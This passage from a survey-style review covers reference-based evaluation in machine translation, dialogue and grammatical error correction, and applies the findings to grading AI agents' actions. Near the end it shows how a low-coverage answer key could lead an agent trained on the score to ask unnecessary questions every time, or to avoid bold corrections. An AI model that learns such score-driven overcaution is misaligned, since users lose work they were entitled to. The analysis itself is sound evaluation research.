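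The networks helped with scoring, but less than their size suggests. Dreyer and Marcu measured how well each score correlated with the number of edits a person needed to correct a translation. For single Chinese sentences, the correlation was 0.71 for the networks and 0.61 for BLEU with four references. For single Arabic sentences, it was 0.64 and 0.68, so four ordinary references did slightly better than billions of constructed ones. However, the networks ranked five Chinese-English systems in the same order as human judges, which BLEU did not.

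This probably didn't become normal practice because it takes so much time. Each annotator needed 2 to 2.5 hours per sentence, and Dreyer and Marcu recommended two or three annotators, so each sentence would take 4 to 7.5 hours. At that rate, a test set of 2,000 sentences would take 8,000 to 15,000 hours.

### Do more references help?

Two later studies seem to disagree. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, studied 22 English-German systems submitted in 2019 to WMT, a yearly conference where translation systems compete and people rate the results. They bought a second professional translation of the test set and asked linguists to paraphrase both translations as much as possible without changing the meaning.

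They then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely BLEU's ranking of the systems matched the human ranking. τ is the share of system pairs that BLEU puts in the same order as the human raters, minus the share it puts in the opposite order.

| References | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 0.76 |
| Original and second translation, pooled | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.79 |
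| Paraphrase of the second translation | 0.77 |
| Both paraphrases, pooled | 0.79 |
| All four, pooled | 0.75 |

Pooling never beat the best single reference in the pool. The paraphrases did better than the translations they came from, although raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate. The differences are small. The 22 systems make 231 pairs, so the rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means BLEU ranked about eight more pairs correctly. The improvement was clearest among the best systems, where the usual references work worst.

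Freitag and colleagues blame translationese, the tendency of translators to keep the word order and phrasing of the source language. A second translator tends to do the same, so pooling two translations adds little variety. In the original reference, the four-word sequence that the winning system matched most often was the German for ", he said." With the paraphrases, its most frequent matches carried more of the content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". Paraphrases also matched far less often, so when Freitag and colleagues pooled all four references, the ordinary translations largely determined the score.

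This breaks the condition that errors cancel out between systems. In a separate comparison, human raters gave 84.5 to a system trained only on translated text and 87.8 to one that had also learned from ordinary German text and wrote more naturally. BLEU with the original reference reversed that order, giving the first system 39.4 and the second 37.9. BLEU with the paraphrased reference ranked them in the same order as the raters, at 12.5 and 12.9.

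Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, reached a more favourable conclusion about using several references. They had four human translations of a small English-Czech test set, made by translators ranging from ordinary agencies to translation scholars. They tested how well six scores, including BLEU, ranked different translations of the same sentence. With one reference, the average τ ranged from 0.129 to 0.154. Scoring each translation against each of the four references separately raised it to 0.166 when they averaged the four results and 0.165 when they took the highest. Adding more references helped up to about seven.

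Freitag and colleagues pooled n-grams from the references, while Zouhar and Bojar compared with one whole reference at a time. The studies also differ in what they ranked, which probably matters more. Suppose the error in a sentence's score is the sum of a bias b that all the references share and random variation, with standard deviation σ, that depends on the translator's wording. Averaging over n sentences and k references leaves b unchanged and reduces the random part to σ/√(nk), if the errors are independent. For a single sentence, going from one reference to four halves the random part. For a test set of about 2,000 sentences, the random part is only σ/45 even with one reference, so most of the remaining error is the shared bias, which more translations in the same style don't remove.

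This would also explain a second apparent conflict. In Zouhar and Bojar's test, the scholars' translation was the most expensive and careful, but it made a worse reference than one from a good agency. The scholars had restructured many sentences to sound more natural, as the paraphrasers did for Freitag and colleagues. Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, also found that a paraphrase made a worse reference when a neural metric scored single English-German sentences. The metric's correlation with expert ratings was 0.45 and 0.44 with two ordinary references, and 0.39 with a paraphrase. Averaging over the two ordinary references raised it to 0.47, and adding the paraphrase lowered it to 0.46. A heavily reworded reference shares little with most good translations, so the score it gives any one of them is noisy. Over a whole test set the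 noise averages out, and the reference's smaller bias becomes an advantage.

Recordings of agents' tasks can share a bias too. If every demonstrator was trained to open the reservation first, an agent that looks up the customer first will get no credit for that step, even with ten more recordings.

The choice between the average and the maximum score also matters more for actions than for translations. Good translations of the same sentence usually share many words, so a good candidate gets some credit from each reference, but two acceptable actions may have nothing in common. If the key lists all three acceptable actions in the flight example and the agent looks up the customer, the average is 1/3 and the maximum is 1, which is the correct score because the lookup is acceptable.

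### Scoring errors instead of similarity

Newer methods rely less on shared words. One kind, the learned metric, is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one, COMET-22. It converts the source sentence, the candidate and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and predicts a rating from those numbers, so it can give a good score to a candidate that shares few words with the reference.

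Quality estimation scores the candidate against the source, without a reference. COMETKiwi-22 does this with much the same design and training data as COMET-22. A model judge can also do it.

Both kinds of metric need human ratings for training or testing. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), an annotator marks each error in a translation and records its type and severity. Lavie and colleagues explain that a minor error usually deducts one point and a major error five. In a simpler method, ESA (Error Span Annotation), the annotator marks errors and their severity but not their type, then gives the translation an overall score from 0 to 100.

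Error annotation handles multiple right answers more directly than any number of references, because a translation with no errors gets full marks however unusual its wording. "Morning flights cost less than evening flights" would lose no points, while the version with "pricier" would presumably lose five for a major error.

### Are references still useful?

In WMT's 2025 competition for evaluation methods, Lavie and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings in two ways. One was how well they agreed about which of two systems was better, taking account of how clear the difference was. The other was how often they agreed about two translations of the same text, counting ties. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

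| Evaluator | Uses a reference? | Comparing systems | Comparing single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3 with special instructions) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 (a learned metric) | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
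| COMETKiwi-22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity of word meanings) | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (shared runs of characters) | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |

Language models that scored translations without references were among the best at comparing systems but poor at comparing single translations. On single translations, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than a control metric that scored 0.494 without receiving the source or the reference. TASER and MetricX-25 provide the cleanest comparison of scoring with and without references, because each ran both ways, and both did better with references.

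Lavie and colleagues were surprised that old metrics such as chrF performed so well, and they couldn't fully explain it. They suggest that the difficult, paragraph-length texts and the wider range of languages may have contributed.

By 2026 language models had taken the lead in both comparisons. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces results from that year's competition for eight language pairs:

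| Evaluator | Uses a reference? | Comparing systems | Comparing single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (gemba-poly) | No | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The figures for single translations aren't comparable with those from 2025, because the organisers switched to a measure based on correlation and the languages changed. Still, the best reference-free models now clearly beat chrF on single translations, and they beat it slightly in comparing systems. The strength of the model matters, since the older Llama model and COMETKiwi-22 also worked without references but did worse than chrF on both measures.

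The references may also have been weaker in 2026. According to WMT (2026), people wrote the references from scratch for some language pairs, but other pairs had corrected machine translations or purely automatic ones. This could have put metrics that depend on references at a disadvantage.

Human references are no longer reliably better than the machine translations scored against them. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT's expert annotations, which cover both. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, none ranked first in any of the three pairs, and the two English-German references came sixth and ninth out of 19. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair and year. A similarity score penalizes a translation for differing from such a reference, even where the translation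 is better.

Kim and colleagues also deliberately damaged references and checked how often a metric scored the same translation higher with the damaged reference than with the clean one. Averaged over seven kinds of damage, this happened 7% to 8% of the time for two recent learned metrics and 15% for chrF. But chrF's average comes almost entirely from references with replaced names, which raised its score in 98% of cases, by 43 points on average. Replacing a name should normally reduce the overlap with an unchanged translation, so those references probably differed in some other way too. For the other six kinds of damage, chrF's rate was about 1%, lower than either learned metric's.

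Giving a reference to a strong language model judge can help or do harm. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) reviews experiments in which the reference generally improved model judges' agreement with people more than the source text did. A good reference is useful, but a judge that relies on it may overlook the source when the two conflict. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), adding a reference changed a Gemini judge's correlation with human ratings by less than 0.07 and did not consistently improve it.

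Without a reference, an agent's actions are harder to judge than a translation. A translation judge can find most of what it needs in the source text. To decide whether an airline agent may move a passenger, a judge also needs the airline's policy, the fare conditions and the state of the database at that moment. A recorded action is indirect evidence of all three, because the person who took it presumably checked them.

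## What did dialogue evaluation learn from having many good replies?

A message can have several good replies that mean quite different things, which dialogue researchers call the one-to-many problem. If a passenger writes "I'd like to move to an earlier flight", an airline agent could answer "Which date are you travelling?" or "What's your booking code?" A grader with only the first question as a reference would reject the second, even if it could recognise every paraphrase of the first. In translation, a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would need only one reference, because good translations of a sentence mean the same thing.

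Whether two replies are equally acceptable also depends on the conversation before them. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone suggesting a movie. "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" and "Nah, let's do something active" are equally good replies. If the previous message had been "Have you heard of any good movies recently?", only the one about Turing would fit. A metric that compares the two replies without considering the conversation gives the same score in both cases.

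### Similarity to one recorded reply

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested whether similarity to a recorded reply tracks quality in open-domain dialogue (conversation with no set task). They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from Ubuntu, a technical help forum. Each had five candidate replies: one drawn at random, three from different dialogue systems and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5, and Liu and colleagues kept the 23 whose ratings agreed reasonably well with the others'.

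The table shows rank correlations with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. BLEU-2 counts matching words and word pairs, while ROUGE finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both replies. The embedding average turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near, then compares the averages of the two replies. The middle column comes from Lowe and colleagues, who later reanalysed the Twitter data.

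| Metric | Twitter | Twitter, speaker tags removed | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | not reported | −0.14 |

When Liu and colleagues split the raters into two random halves, the two halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so the raters largely agreed on which replies were good.

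Even the modest Twitter correlations came mostly from the speaker tags at the start of every message, which BLEU had counted as matching words. With only 100 replies, a correlation below about 0.2 is hard to tell from zero, but Lowe and colleagues also collected ratings for 4,104 new replies, and BLEU-2's correlation with those ratings was 0.04.

A metric can reliably separate systems without measuring quality. On the Ubuntu forum, the embedding average gave one neural system 0.650 and a keyword search 0.571, with margins of error of 0.003, but it had no detectable relationship with people's judgments of individual replies.

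High similarity to a recorded reply is better evidence that a reply is good than low similarity is that it is bad. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space with Next Sentence Prediction*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked three people to rate the 200 system replies that shared the most words with the recorded reply, and the raters judged all 200 good. They also judged 400 of 600 replies with little overlap to be good. Zhao and colleagues built this sample to test a metric, so the two-thirds figure does not estimate how often unusual replies are good in general. The same asymmetry makes step matching "partially verifiable" for agents.

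Looser measures of similarity can also give bad replies high scores. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, someone writes that they have never felt sadder. The recorded reply offers to listen and ends with "youre welcome". A system replied "i'm just so happy for you", and the metrics based on word meanings scored it highly, probably because "happy" and "welcome" tend to appear in similar contexts.

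### Collecting more replies

In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) added more reference replies to the test set of DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. They cut the test set's 1,000 conversations at each turn to get 6,740 contexts. For each context, a crowdworker wrote four different replies, giving five references with the original. In a check of 100 contexts, raters found 92% of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals.

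People then rated 500 replies that four systems and a human had written for 100 of the contexts. Each metric compared a reply with every reference separately and kept the highest score.

| Metric | Rank correlation, one reference | Rank correlation, five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms) | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
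| Vector extrema (compares word meanings) | 0.19 | 0.28 |

When Gupta and colleagues varied the number of references, the correlation rose steeply up to three to five references, rose more slowly up to about seven, and levelled off at around eight. They take this to mean that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough, but a correlation can stop rising long before the references include most good replies.

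The metrics improve but remain weak. The improvement is larger than one might expect from translation, where Freitag and colleagues found that a second translation added little because translators share habits. Here the crowdworkers were told to write replies that differed from each other, which presumably helped.

One example shows why the extra references are needed. A customer says "excuse me. check please." and the recorded reply is "ok, how was everything?" A system answered "sure, I'll grab it and be right with you", which people rated 5 out of 5 on average. Its BLEU-2 score was 0.0275, and it shares only a comma with the recorded reply.

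With the crowdworkers' replies added, the score rose to 0.3257. The closest one is "I'll be right back with it". Counting punctuation, and counting "I'll" as two words, 7 of the system's 12 words match and so do 2 of its 11 word pairs, "I'll" and "be right". The score is the geometric mean of those two shares:

√(7/12 · 2/11) = 0.3257

The most important word in the system's reply, "grab", adds nothing to its score. "Sure, I'll burn it and be right with you" would also score 0.3257. So the extra references raised a good reply's score, but the metric still didn't measure what made the reply good.

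### Why a single reference rewards the generic

Suppose 60% of the people who might have written the recorded reply would ask the passenger for a booking code and 40% would ask for the date. A system that always asks for the booking code matches the reference 60% of the time. A system that varies its questions exactly as people do matches 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Both systems always reply acceptably, but the first scores higher because it always asks the most common question.

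Partial credit makes this worse, because a system can earn points for words that occur in nearly every reply. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) scored a "reply" made of the ten most common tokens in a conversation dataset, ". i the , that a to it is of". Its F-1 score for word overlap was 25.6, 3.6 points higher than a trained neural network's.

Scoring against a single reference also underrates human replies. In Gupta and colleagues' data, human replies scored 0.051 on BLEU-2 with one reference, lower than three of the four systems. With several references, the human replies scored 0.164 and the best system scored 0.106. The same crowdworker probably wrote the human reply and some of the references, which may have raised the human score a little. Even with several references, two of the six similarity metrics, both of which compare word meanings, scored a system above the humans.

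Adding more references doesn't penalise dull replies, because it raises the scores of replies like "I don't know" along with the rest. A dull reply is often acceptable, so this is a fault only if the score is supposed to measure how good a reply is.

### Metrics that read the conversation

If a reply has to fit the conversation, a metric should presumably look at the conversation. ADEM, the metric that Lowe and colleagues proposed, learns from human ratings. A neural network turns the context, the recorded reply and the system's reply into lists of numbers, c, r and x. The score is:

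score = (c · Mx + r · Nx − α) / β

Each dot is a dot product, which is large when two lists point the same way. M and N are tables of numbers learned from the ratings, and α and β put the result on a scale from 1 to 5. A reply scores well if it suits the context, resembles the reference, or does both.

On replies held out from training, ADEM's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. A version that used only the context reached 0.37 and one that used only the reference reached 0.35, so the context was at least as useful as the reference. Such a metric is meant to judge new systems, but ADEM did worse on systems it hadn't seen. When Lowe and colleagues removed one source of replies from the training data and tested on that source alone, the average correlation was 0.15. Some of this drop is expected, because replies from one source vary less in quality.

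ADEM was easy to fool. In *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019), Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues ran it on Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. ADEM gave those replies an average score of 2.75. Reversing the word order left the average at 2.75, and the reversed reply scored higher than the original 49% of the time. The reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the recorded reply in 87% of conversations.

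They trace part of the trouble to the formula. For a given context and reference, only x varies, and the score is a straight-line function of it. A reply whose x is halfway between those of two good replies therefore gets the average of their scores, regardless of what it means. When good replies are scattered and bad ones lie between them, no choice of M and N can separate the good from the bad.

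Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017) avoided the need for human ratings in *RUBER*. One part of their metric measures similarity to the recorded reply. The other is a neural network that scores how well a reply fits the message before it. They trained the network on real message-reply pairs from a Chinese forum to score the real reply above one picked at random.

For a system that retrieved existing replies, similarity to the reference reply correlated with human ratings at 0.32, fit with the message at 0.43, and the average of the two at 0.49. Taking the higher of the two scores gave only 0.36, worse than fit alone, even though a good reply can fit the message without resembling the reference. Each score is sometimes high for a bad reply, and when only the higher one counts, an error in either is enough to rate the reply well. Taking the highest similarity across several references is safer because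 each reference is known to be good.

USR, Mehri and Eskenazi's metric, scores replies without a reference. It uses a language model to estimate separate qualities, such as whether a reply is natural, is interesting and uses a supplied fact, and combines them into an overall score. Its rank correlations with human ratings were 0.42 and 0.48 on two datasets, where agreement between individual raters was 0.72 and 0.66.

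Their ratings also give a reason not to treat the recorded reply as the best possible one. New replies written by people averaged 4.80 out of 5 on both datasets, while the original recorded replies averaged 4.25 and 4.36. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the new writers were trying to produce one good reply while the original speakers were holding a conversation. Still, as with translation, scoring replies by their similarity to the recorded one would mark down many of the better replies.

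### Wrong replies that sound relevant

A reply picked at random from another conversation is usually off topic. A network trained to reject such replies can do well by checking whether the topic matches, without learning to judge whether the reply makes sense.

*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced DailyDialog++, a dataset with five good replies for each of about 19,000 contexts. For about 11,000 of those contexts, it also has five wrong replies that deliberately reuse words or ideas from the conversation. In one conversation, a speaker says that doing 30 push-ups a minute is "a piece of cake" and the other doubts it. One good reply is "Start your timer, here we go", and one wrong reply is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?"

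The paper tested several evaluators, including its own, DEB, a language model trained on 727 million pairs of Reddit comments. Another, RUBER-Large, is a bigger version of the network that RUBER uses to judge how well a reply fits the conversation. Each test had equal numbers of good and wrong replies, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Evaluator | Wrong replies used in training | Accuracy against random wrong replies | Accuracy against misleading wrong replies |
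|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Random | 88% | 67% |
| DEB | Misleading | 86% | 82% |
| DEB | Both | 89% | 93% |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82% | 69% |
| RUBER-Large | Misleading | 64% | 90% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 80% | 87% |

Most errors on misleading replies were false acceptances. The learned evaluators did much better than word counting on the easier test, which used random wrong replies. Counting shared single words scored 61% on that test with one reference reply and about 70% with four.

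Training on misleading replies recovered most of the lost performance, but RUBER-Large became much worse at rejecting random replies when it was trained only on misleading ones. It may have replaced one shortcut with another, such as treating words borrowed from the conversation as a sign of a bad reply. DEB's 93% was measured on the same kind of misleading reply it was trained on, written by the same group of people, so it is weak evidence of how DEB would handle a new kind.

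The same test could apply to agents. A judge that has only seen airline actions contrasted with, for example, actions from a cooking app may learn to accept any action that involves bookings, including wrongly cancelling the passenger's booking.

### A reference as a yardstick

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *RADE*, cite earlier findings that evaluators without references tend to favour the output of models similar to themselves. Their metric, RADE, still uses the recorded reply as a reference, but it doesn't deduct points for every departure from it, as conventional metrics do. It reads the conversation, the reference and the new reply together and predicts a quality score for both replies, so a new reply can differ completely from the reference and still score higher.

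This requires references that have scores. Shi and colleagues hired 40 annotators for about 10,000 conversations covering small talk, emotional support and chats in which each speaker plays a character. The annotators saw the recorded reply with its score, rated a system's reply on the same scale, and could correct the recorded reply's score if it looked wrong. Training reduces the metric's errors on both scores, with an extra penalty to push the new reply's score above the reference's when people preferred the new reply. The metric also learns to write replies, which is meant to help it account for the range of things someone could say.

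On the test data released with USR, RADE reached a rank correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, 4.3 points above the best earlier method. That is a fairly small gain for a lot of annotation. Seeing a scored reply first may also anchor annotators' ratings, making them more consistent but not more accurate.

More recent work has used language models to write the alternative replies. *DRE* (2025), which combines small and large language models to evaluate dialogue, needed several replies per conversation for two datasets that had only one. It had GPT-4 write five good replies and five misleading wrong ones for each conversation, then revise them. This is far cheaper than hiring people, but the answer key then reflects GPT-4's standard for a good reply. An evaluator built on a similar model could agree with the key because both make the same errors. This is one of several judge biases that also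 matter when scoring agents.

### What carries over to agents

Agent actions have the same one-to-many problem as dialogue replies, so the grader has to judge whether an action makes sense in the current state. RADE's use of a reference suits this well, because a judge can see that the recorded agent opened the reservation and then decide whether asking for the date would have been as reasonable at that point.

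The tests that break dialogue metrics are also worth running on judges of agent actions. One is to give the judge the same action in every state, like the reply "fantastic! how are you?" in dialogue, and count how often the judge accepts it. Another is to give it wrong actions that look relevant, such as refunding the ticket of a passenger who wants to change flights. Both tests take little effort, and a judge that does well on ordinary examples can still fail them.

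The numbers from dialogue evaluation apply less well to agent actions. Five references helped in conversation partly because an unlisted reply could still earn credit for sharing a phrase with a listed one, which an unlisted action usually can't. But an agent choosing among six actions has far fewer options than someone making conversation, so it may be possible to list every acceptable action.

The biggest difference between agent actions and dialogue replies is that actions have effects. Tao and colleagues note that older, task-specific dialogue systems had measures such as how often the user's goal was completed, and that "completion" makes little sense for small talk. Researchers on open-domain dialogue had to rely on people's opinions, so every correlation in their studies is with those opinions. A checker for an airline agent can often look in the database instead.

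But some of an agent's actions leave no change to check. Useful questions, pointless questions and unnecessary look-ups all leave the database as it was. Grading these steps is much closer to grading a conversation.

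## How many recorded answers would be enough?

In dialogue, correlations with human ratings stop rising at about eight references, but eight references may not include most of the good replies. Researchers have studied how many references would be needed to include most of the good answers in grammatical error correction, where a system corrects sentences written by language learners. The system can also leave a sentence unchanged, much as an agent can stop or ask a question instead of acting.

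For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) had ten native English speakers correct the same 50 student essays. One sentence begins "To put it in the nutshell". Most of the ten changed this to "To put it in a nutshell" or "In a nutshell", one wrote "In summary", and one left the phrase unchanged. They also changed the rest of the sentence in different ways, so no two of the ten versions were the same.

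### Coverage and bias

Coverage is the probability that an acceptable answer, drawn as people would produce it, is among the recorded references. Suppose every reference is acceptable, and the grader accepts only answers that match one exactly. A system then scores a point when its answer is acceptable and also in the key:

measured accuracy = true accuracy · probability that an acceptable answer from the system is in the key

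If the system's acceptable answers follow the same distribution as people's, that probability is the coverage, so:

true accuracy − measured accuracy = true accuracy · (1 − coverage)

With a coverage of 0.5, an agent that acts acceptably 90% of the time would score 0.45 instead of 0.9 because of false rejections. Adding more test items doesn't reduce this bias.

More references per item do help. If k people answer independently, an answer that each of them gives with probability p is missing from all k references with probability (1 − p)^k. The average coverage is therefore:

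the sum of p · (1 − (1 − p)^k) over all acceptable answers

In the flight example, suppose half of an airline's staff would start by looking up the reservation, 30% by looking up the customer and 20% by asking about the date. On average, one recording covers 38% of their choices, five cover 87% and ten cover 97%.

Rare answers are much harder to collect. If one person in a thousand would give a particular answer, 20 references have a 2% chance of including it, and it takes almost 700 to reach an even chance.

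### How many valid corrections does a sentence have?

Choshen and Abend (2018, *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*) took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from the same kind of student essays. They asked crowdworkers to correct them only where necessary and not to improve the style. Choshen and Abend then estimated the full distribution of corrections, including ones no crowdworker had written, using a statistical method that geneticists use to estimate how many variants of a gene exist.

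| Corrections counted | Average number per sentence | Share of total probability |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a probability of at least 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| At least 1% | 8.72 | 58% |
| At least 0.1% | 74.34 | 75% |
| All | 1,351 | 100% |

The last quarter of the probability is spread over nearly 1,300 corrections. To check whether these were crowdworkers' mistakes, Choshen and Abend asked three people to judge whether corrections were valid. Rare corrections were judged valid about as often as common ones, and even the rarest were judged valid 78% of the time.

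The total of 1,351 is extrapolated and probably quite rough. In a parallel experiment on simplifying sentences, Choshen and Abend collected about 53 versions of each sentence and estimated that 2,636 existed. But the case against small answer keys doesn't depend on the exact total, only on rare corrections together making up a large share.

Choshen and Abend then calculated the score of a perfect corrector, whose corrections follow the same distribution as people's. With 20 references per sentence and exact matching, it would score only about 0.5, and one more reference would add just 0.004. Even if the grader checked only which words the corrector changed, and not the replacements, the score with ten references would be 0.54.

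The usual measure, F0.5, compares individual changes instead of whole sentences. It works like F1 but gives more weight to the share of the system's changes that are in the key. With two references per sentence, as in a standard test set, the perfect corrector scores 0.42.

If up to a fifth of people's corrections are invalid, a fair estimate of this corrector's accuracy might be nearer 0.8 than 1, which is still far above 0.5.

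Real systems lose points in the same way. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,730 cases in which the correction from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for the task differed from the reference. Two language models compared each pair, and people decided when the models disagreed. The final judgements were that GPT-4o's correction was better in 36% of cases, the reference was better in 26%, and the two were equally valid in 38%. The model judges may be biased towards another model's wording, but most of these mismatches were probably not mistakes.

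### Why not divide by the human score?

People also score badly against each other's corrections, so Bryant and Ng proposed dividing a system's score by the average score of a person against the same number of references. Here are their F0.5 scores, out of 100, for people and for the best of three systems:

| References | Average person | Best system | System as a share of person |
|---|---|---|---|
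| 1 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 61% |
| 2 | 56.7 | 37.8 | 67% |
| 5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 72% |
| 9 | 72.6 | 53.5 | 74% |

Dividing doesn't work because low coverage doesn't reduce every score by the same proportion. If it did, the last column would stay the same as the number of references grew, but it rises from 61% to 74%.

The adjusted score can also exceed 100%. Choshen and Abend found that two systems had a higher F0.5 than their perfect corrector, which imitated crowdworkers. Bryant and Ng's annotators scored higher than that corrector, averaging 56.7 against two references. *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 66 to 73 for eight newer systems on the same essays, whose official key has two references. Dividing by 56.7 gives 117% to 128%. No system can be 28% more accurate than people if people's corrections count as correct.

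### The incentive to do nothing

A system can outscore people by changing only what it is likely to get credit for. Suppose it suspects that a phrase is wrong. Let p(detect) be the probability that the phrase really is wrong, and p(correct) the probability that the phrase is wrong and the system's best correction is valid. Leaving the phrase alone scores a point with probability 1 − p(detect). Changing it scores a point with probability p(correct) · coverage. So, as Choshen and Abend show, leaving it alone pays when:

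p(correct) · coverage < 1 − p(detect)

If p(detect) is 0.8 and p(correct) is 0.6, the system should change the phrase, since it would be right 60% of the time instead of 20%. But if coverage is 0.3, changing the phrase scores 0.18 points on average, while leaving it alone scores 0.2. Changing the phrase scores higher only when coverage is above one third.

The required coverage is higher when the score penalizes wrong changes more than missed errors, as F0.5 does. If each change that isn't in the key lowers the score by half a point, changing the phrase raises the expected score only when coverage is above 0.78.

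The systems that Choshen and Abend tested made far fewer changes than people did. In one annotator's version of the test essays, 36 sentences had six changed words, while no system changed six words in more than five sentences. The shortfall was largest for errors with many possible corrections, such as a badly chosen noun or verb, and smallest for errors with few, such as a missing plural ending.

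This doesn't prove that low coverage caused the caution, because choosing a better word is also harder than adding an "s". But Choshen and Abend took one system's 100 best candidates for each sentence and picked the one that scored highest against the references. When they used more references, the chosen candidates changed more words, so adding references does favor bolder corrections.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that can either book a flight or stop and ask the passenger a question. Suppose a question is necessary in 20% of cases, and the agent's booking would be acceptable in 60%. If the answer key lists only 30% of acceptable bookings, but any sensible question is marked correct when one is necessary, booking scores 0.18 on average and asking scores 0.2. An agent trained on this score would learn to ask every time, even though a question is unnecessary in 80% of cases.

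Low coverage favours the option whose probability of being right, multiplied by its coverage, is highest, and that isn't always the cautious option. If the answer key contained only the reservation look-up, an agent would learn not to ask about the date.

### Ranking systems takes less coverage than measuring them

In Bryant and Ng's data, the best system's score nearly doubled as the number of references rose from one to nine, but the order of the three systems never changed. If coverage is the same for every system, it multiplies all their accuracies by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. This is how dialogue correlations can level off near eight references while many good replies are still missing.

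Low coverage still makes a ranking less certain. With a coverage of 0.3, true accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 would be measured as 0.27 and 0.24. An evaluator would then need about 17 times as many independent test items to detect the difference with the same confidence as at full coverage.

If coverage differs between systems, the worse one can come out ahead however many items there are, as it did with one recorded action. The same can happen when the key for the flight example contains both look-ups but not the question about the date:

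| | Looks up reservation or customer | Asks about the date | Makes a mistake | True accuracy | Share of acceptable actions in the key | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Second agent | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 86% | 0.60 |

The first agent is 1.3 times as accurate as the second, but the share of acceptable actions that the key includes is 1.7 times as large for the second agent. The scores rank the agents in the wrong order whenever the less accurate agent's advantage in coverage is larger than its disadvantage in accuracy.

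Rozovskaya and Roth (2021), in *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, found this in real data. Correction systems produce a ranked list of candidates for each sentence. For 100 sentences from each of four datasets, annotators took the candidates themselves and fixed only the errors that remained, which gave each candidate its own reference. On BEA, an English dataset, the results were:

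| | Valid changes that the fixed reference credits | F0.5, fixed reference | F0.5, own reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's first choice | 84 of 114 | 58.4 | 77.8 |
| System's second choice | 87 of 158 | 48.4 | 82.5 |

The second choices made more valid changes, but fewer of those changes were in the fixed reference. The order also reversed on one of two Russian datasets, and on the other two datasets gaps of 13 and 19 points shrank to two points or less. Someone editing a system's output may accept wording they would never have written, so the scores against the systems' own references could be too high.

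Choshen and Abend warned that the usual validation, which correlates a metric's scores with human ratings, can't detect this bias if all the systems are similarly cautious. Zhan and colleagues' results support this. On essays about social media, the standard edit-matching score correlated at 0.71 with people's ratings of twelve systems. When the comparison also included two sets of corrections that reworded the sentences more freely, the correlation fell to −0.22. On essays about genetic testing, it fell from 0.81 to 0.05.

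So an evaluator can use a fairly small key to compare two versions of the same agent if they tend to choose the same kinds of action. The same key is much riskier for comparing an agent that asks questions with one that looks everything up.

### Can models write the missing references?

Nobody is likely to pay for hundreds of human answers per test item, but language models can produce that many answers cheaply. *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025) had each of three Japanese models write a million answers to every question, then used fixed rules to remove bad ones.

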